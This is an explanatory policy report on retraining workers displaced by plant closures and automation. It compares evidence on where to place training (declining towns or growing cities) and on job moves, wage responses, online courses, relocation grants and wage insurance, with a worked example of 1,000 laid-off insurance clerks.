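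Tax records can show what someone earns and which industry they work in, but not whether they drive a lorry or schedule the deliveries. Researchers need occupation codes for that, but local boards can choose whether to report them, and many state wage records don't include them. Until more places collect these codes, researchers will know much more about what American trainees earn than about how easily a machine could do their new jobs.

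## Should training go where jobs are lost or where jobs are opening?

Sector programmes get good results by placing trainees with employers who are hiring, but a town that has just lost its main employer has few of those. A government that can pay for 1,000 extra training places may therefore have to choose between the town where people have lost their jobs and a city 80 miles away where employers can't find staff.

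One reason to offer training in the town where jobs were lost is that many workers will look for new ones there, because they have a mortgage, a partner with a job or parents nearby. They may never take a course in the city. They also give up less by studying, because there are few local jobs they could take instead. A skilled workforce might attract a new employer. Chen and colleagues take this side, arguing that vocational provision should grow faster than city size in China's large non-advantaged cities.

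The case for training people in the city is that the jobs are there. A welding certificate is of little use if nobody within reach hires welders, and extra graduates only add to the competition for the few openings. Employers who are hiring can lend equipment, advise on what to teach and interview graduates. If trainees will have to leave town to use their new skills anyway, it makes sense to teach them near the employers. Spending the money in the town could also encourage people to stay where their prospects are poor.

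### Does training work better when unemployment is high?

*Are Training Programs More Effective When Unemployment Is High?* (Lechner and Wunsch, 2006) uses West German records to compare people who started training between 1986 and 1995 with similar unemployed people who did not, following both for up to eight years. For each extra percentage point of national unemployment at the start of a course, the effect of training on employment was 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points larger. If a course raised employment by five points when unemployment was 6%, the same course would raise it by about seven to ten points at 9%.

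Part of the explanation is that people look less for work while they are on a course, which economists call the lock-in effect. Suppose that during a nine-month course, 60 out of 100 similar jobseekers who are not training would find work in a boom, but only 30 would in a recession. Trainees would then miss fewer jobs in a recession. Lechner and Wunsch suggest that this early difference could also explain the better long-term results, even if the skills are worth the same in a boom and a recession.

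People who trained when unemployment was high had also worked more in the previous six years, and more of them had a qualification. But the pattern remained when Lechner and Wunsch compared the same kinds of people on the same kinds of courses.

Among the programmes for unemployed people covered by 207 evaluations in dozens of countries, those that provided training raised employment by an average of 2 percentage points in the first year after a course and 6.6 points in the second. In Denmark, France, Germany and the United States, programmes of all types had an effect about 10 points larger when economic growth was 3 points slower. However, 147 of the 200 estimates for those four countries were German, and much of the pattern came from programmes in the early 2000s. Across all countries, the effect was only 0.6 points larger when unemployment was 1 point higher, a difference that could easily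 be due to chance.

### Why is a declining town different from a recession?

These findings seem to support training in places with high unemployment, but they mostly compare good and bad years in the same country. Recessions usually end, so someone who starts a course at the worst point may finish as employers begin hiring again. But a town that has lost its main industry may not recover.

Lechner and Wunsch found that training had a larger effect when unemployment was high at the start of the course, but a smaller one when unemployment was high at the time they measured the results. Suppose each extra percentage point of unemployment at the start adds one point to the effect, and each extra point when results are measured takes one away. The effect would then be three points larger in a place where unemployment falls from 9% to 6% than in a place where it stays at 6%. In a place where it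 stays at 9%, the two changes would cancel out, and training would do no better than where unemployment stays at 6%.

Lechner and Wunsch also compared regions directly. Long-term employment effects were only about one point larger where unemployment was high. Because they had so few trainees, they included some regions in both the high- and low-unemployment groups, which would hide part of any real difference. They warn that their samples were too small for a credible regional analysis.

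A French experiment with job-search help for unemployed graduates gives better evidence on how local conditions matter. Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly varied the share of jobseekers who were offered help in 235 local areas. The people who got help were more likely to find stable work, but partly at the expense of other jobseekers in the same area, especially where jobs were scarce. Training might do less harm to other jobseekers if it fills jobs that would otherwise stay empty. American training records can't show whether it does, because they don't separate the effect of a good local workforce board from that of a good local economy.

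People who train in a depressed town miss few job offers while they are in class, but they may struggle to find work there that uses their new qualification.

### How far will displaced workers go?

Most displaced workers stay where they are, as routine manual workers did in the European regions Barreto and colleagues studied. David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and colleagues found something similar in data up to 2019 on American workers and places hit by Chinese imports. After the shock, fewer people moved into or out of these places. Total employment eventually recovered, but mainly because young people and immigrants took new jobs in services such as health care and restaurants. Few former factory workers moved into those jobs.

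This result does not fully support either side. New jobs opened in many of the places that had lost factories, so the choice between places losing jobs and places gaining them was less stark than it seemed. But a local recovery did not mean that the displaced workers had recovered, and a college that followed only vacancies could have filled its courses with school leavers instead.

Moving doesn't guarantee a better job either. In Norway, Kristiina Huttunen, Jarle Møen and Kjell Salvanes found that losing a job made people more likely to move to another region, but that those who moved lost more income than those who stayed. Many had moved to be near their parents.

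Jobseekers are also reluctant to travel far. Ioana Marinescu and Roland Rathelot found that people on an American jobs website were 35% less likely to apply for a job ten miles away than for one in their own postcode area. They calculated that moving jobseekers to the best locations would cut national unemployment by only about 5%, because most already lived reasonably close to vacancies. Distance is a much bigger problem in some rural areas. *Strengthening Workforce Development in Rural Areas* (Bozarth and Strifler, 2019) describes the closure of a poultry plant with 300 employees. Its hourly workers were offered jobs at another plant an hour away, which they could not reach without a car, and one man walked for miles to a job fair at a training centre.

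Training may make some people more willing to move away, as Hyman's study of trade layoffs suggests. A move to a better job is a success for the worker, even if local officials see it as a loss.

Displaced workers' low mobility is a strong reason both to train them near home and to teach them trades they can use without moving.

### Do similar jobs offer an escape?

The easiest jobs to move into are usually those that need similar skills, but machines may threaten those jobs too. *Mapping Career Causeways* (Kanders, Djumalieva and colleagues, 2020), a study of this problem for the British innovation foundation Nesta, compared the skills, tasks, working conditions and education required in more than 1,600 European occupations. A move counted as "desirable" if the two jobs were similar enough and the new one paid about as much or more.

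About a third of the desirable moves from high-risk occupations led to other high-risk occupations. Without those moves, the typical high-risk occupation had 15 options, compared with 26 for other occupations. Clerical support jobs averaged only eight options under a slightly stricter definition of safety. A third of high-risk occupations, mainly clerical and business jobs such as accounting assistant, had no very close match among safer occupations.

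Small differences in skills can greatly change how many safe and desirable jobs a worker could move into. Rail traffic controllers had no such options, taxi controllers had five and water traffic coordinators had ten. The last two jobs involve more communication, and water traffic coordinators also do more planning. Kanders and colleagues estimate that learning one of the most useful general skills, such as managing budgets, would open two or three more safe occupations on average. The estimate is based on job descriptions, so it doesn't show that an employer would hire someone who had taken a short budgeting course.

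The risk scores are also old, based on 2018 ratings of how well machine learning could do each task. Of the "safe" moves from high-risk business and administrative jobs, 7% led to computing, where AI has since made many jobs look much less safe. A more basic limit is that the map shows occupations rather than vacancies, so a worker with 15 options might find none of them in the local job adverts.

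### Why don't higher wages fill jobs in health and education?

Health care and education are obvious destinations for displaced workers because many of their jobs are hard to automate. If employers there need more people, one might expect them to raise pay until enough workers arrive. Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique (2025), in *The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks When Occupational Labour Supplies Are Heterogeneous*, used German employment records to estimate how well this works in different occupations. Their main equation is:

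change in employment = 4.8 × (own response × own pay change − sum of [cross response × pay change in each other job])

The responses are based on how often people have moved between each pair of occupations. An occupation that draws workers from many others has a high own response. Two occupations that compete for the same workers have a high cross response.

If pay rises by 1% in one occupation alone, employment there rises by about 0.4% for a group of doctors, dentists, vets and pharmacists (an own response of 0.07) and by about 3.8% for nursery teachers and child nurses (0.80). Medical receptionists were almost as responsive as nursery teachers. Occupations with stricter licensing tended to respond less, so "health care" is too broad a category for planners to use.

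Even the nursery figure can mislead, because much of the response comes from people moving from similar jobs. The cross response between pay in residential and social work and employment in nurseries was 0.46. If pay rises by 1% in both, nursery employment grows by about 1.6% (4.8 × (0.80 − 0.46)), instead of the 3.8% expected when only nurseries raise pay. A nursery can attract staff from a children's home by paying more, but it is harder for either to attract staff from an office.

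The same problem makes it harder to leave a declining job. Böhm and colleagues found that demand for similar occupations tended to rise and fall together. When machine operators looked for other work, for instance, the jobs they could do most easily were often shrinking too. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) also concludes that labour markets have limited capacity to absorb shocks from automation and AI. It finds that they cope better with changes in demand caused by an ageing population, which is somewhat more encouraging for care work.

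The figures for individual occupations describe full-time male workers in West Germany before 2010, and relatively few men worked in nurseries. For their projections, Böhm and colleagues used records from 2012 to 2021 that included women, part-time workers and eastern Germany. They expect automation to raise wages in health and education while employment there grows much less. MiSoC's *Automation will continue to displace workers* (2026), a University of Essex summary of the research, attributes the smaller growth in employment to required qualifications, long training and the commitment these jobs demand. It recommends more places on nursing and teaching courses, along with local help or wage subsidies for workers who can't realistically move into these jobs.

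### A town with 1,000 lost jobs and 300 openings

Suppose an insurance company closes its office in a small town and 1,000 clerks lose their jobs, while local care homes and home-care agencies have 300 openings. This is plausible because older people make up a larger share of the population in rural America than in its cities, and they still need care when an office closes.

If the college opens 1,000 care places to match the job losses, at least 700 graduates will have no local care job, but if it opens only 300 to match the vacancies, at least 700 clerks will not get a training place.

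Even the 300 training places will help less than they seem to, because some clerks will get jobs that other people would have filled. Suppose 240 clerks finish the course and 180 of them get care jobs. Without the course, employers would have filled 200 of the 300 openings with other people and left 100 empty, so at least 80 of the clerks took jobs that would have gone to someone else.

| | Without the course | With the course |
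|---|---|---|
| Openings filled by former clerks | 0 | 180 |
| Openings filled by other people | 200 | 120 |
| Openings left empty | 100 | 0 |
| Former clerks without a care job | 1,000 | 820 |

The college can report that it placed 180 people in work, but total employment has risen by only 100, because 80 of the clerks took jobs that someone else would have had. The training might still be worth paying for, especially if the care homes would otherwise have had to turn residents away.

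Many clerks may not want care jobs. On the Nesta map, only 1% of the safe and desirable moves from high-risk business and administrative jobs led to health care, and 2% to social work. These low shares reflect pay as well as skills, since the map leaves out moves with a large pay cut. If the clerks earned $40,000 and the care jobs pay $32,000, some will keep looking for office work, and it would be wrong to blame a lack of motivation.

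A better plan would base the budget on the number of jobs lost and choose courses that match the vacancies. If the town received $2,500 for each of the 1,000 clerks, roughly the value of an average American training voucher, it would have $2.5 million. Three hundred care courses at $4,000 each would cost $1.2 million. The remaining $1.3 million, less than $1,900 for each of the other 700 people, could pay for job-search help and for courses leading to other work within commuting distance, but it could not also replace their wages.

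This plan settles much of the dispute in places with some suitable openings nearby. It doesn't help much in a place like Lexington, where one closure removed a large part of the local economy.

### Moving the course, the worker or the job

Online courses can bring teaching to a town without a college. They work best for subjects that need only a computer, which are often the subjects where AI is advancing fastest. Training for care work, however, requires practice with real people. American rules require at least 75 hours of training for nursing assistants, including 16 hours of supervised practical work. A college could teach much of the theory online but would still need a local care home to take the trainees.

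Di Xu and Shanna Jaggars examined nearly 500,000 course enrolments at community and technical colleges in Washington State. Students were less likely to finish online courses than classroom ones, and their grades were lower in online courses. The gap was wider for men and for students with weaker academic records, two groups that probably include many laid-off factory workers. But an online course may be the only option for someone who lives two hours from a college. Trials that compare online retraining with no retraining for displaced workers are hard to find.

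Helping workers travel is simpler. In Washington, D.C., the economist David Phillips randomly gave some jobseekers free public transport. They searched for work more intensively, but there was only weak evidence that they found jobs sooner. Free tickets would do little in a county without buses. Bozarth and Strifler describe a staffing agency that gives petrol vouchers to workers who drive their colleagues, though these carpools can collapse when one driver quits.

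Paying people to move has a mixed record. Marco Caliendo, Steffen Künn and Robert Mahlstedt studied German grants that help unemployed people take distant jobs, and found that people who used a grant to relocate did better than similar people who stayed. But they also compared neighbouring districts and found that where job centres promoted mobility support more, jobseekers applied for more distant jobs and fewer local ones, and on average found less work and earned less. It seems safer to offer a grant to someone who already has a job offer elsewhere than to urge everyone to look farther away.

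The third possibility is to attract employers and train people for them. After a paper mill's closure eliminated 40% of the jobs in one rural American region, local colleges asked the remaining employers what they needed. The colleges created seven new programmes, including one in food science for cranberry and egg producers, and charities and companies helped students with travel and childcare. Bozarth and Strifler heard this account from local leaders, so it shows that a town can organise such a response, but not how many mill workers found jobs through it.

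Timothy Bartik, an economist who studies local development, has argued that training customised for particular firms creates local jobs more cheaply than tax breaks do. The evidence is thin, and there seem to be no randomised trials of training tied to new investment in towns that have lost a major employer. The investment may never arrive, or may need few workers. Colleges can limit this risk by waiting for a signed hiring commitment before they buy specialised equipment.

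Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference if they take a new job at lower pay, and it doesn't require them to take a course. America's Trade Adjustment Assistance offered it to workers aged 50 or over who found jobs paying no more than $50,000 a year. It covered half of the loss for up to two years, with a maximum of $10,000 in total. A 55-year-old clerk who went from $40,000 to $32,000 would have received $4,000 a year.

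Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared American workers just old enough to qualify for wage insurance with others slightly too young. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the programme appeared to pay for itself. An earlier Canadian trial, which offered displaced workers three-quarters of their lost pay, had only a small effect on how many went back to full-time work. The American study covered people around 50 who had lost jobs because of trade, so its results may not hold for a 30-year-old replaced by software.

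Wage insurance could make a lower-paid job in a shop or school office acceptable to some of the 820 clerks without a care job. Such a job may suit a 60-year-old better than a two-year course. But wage insurance doesn't create openings, and if hundreds of clerks apply for the same few jobs, most will not get one and so will never receive a payment.
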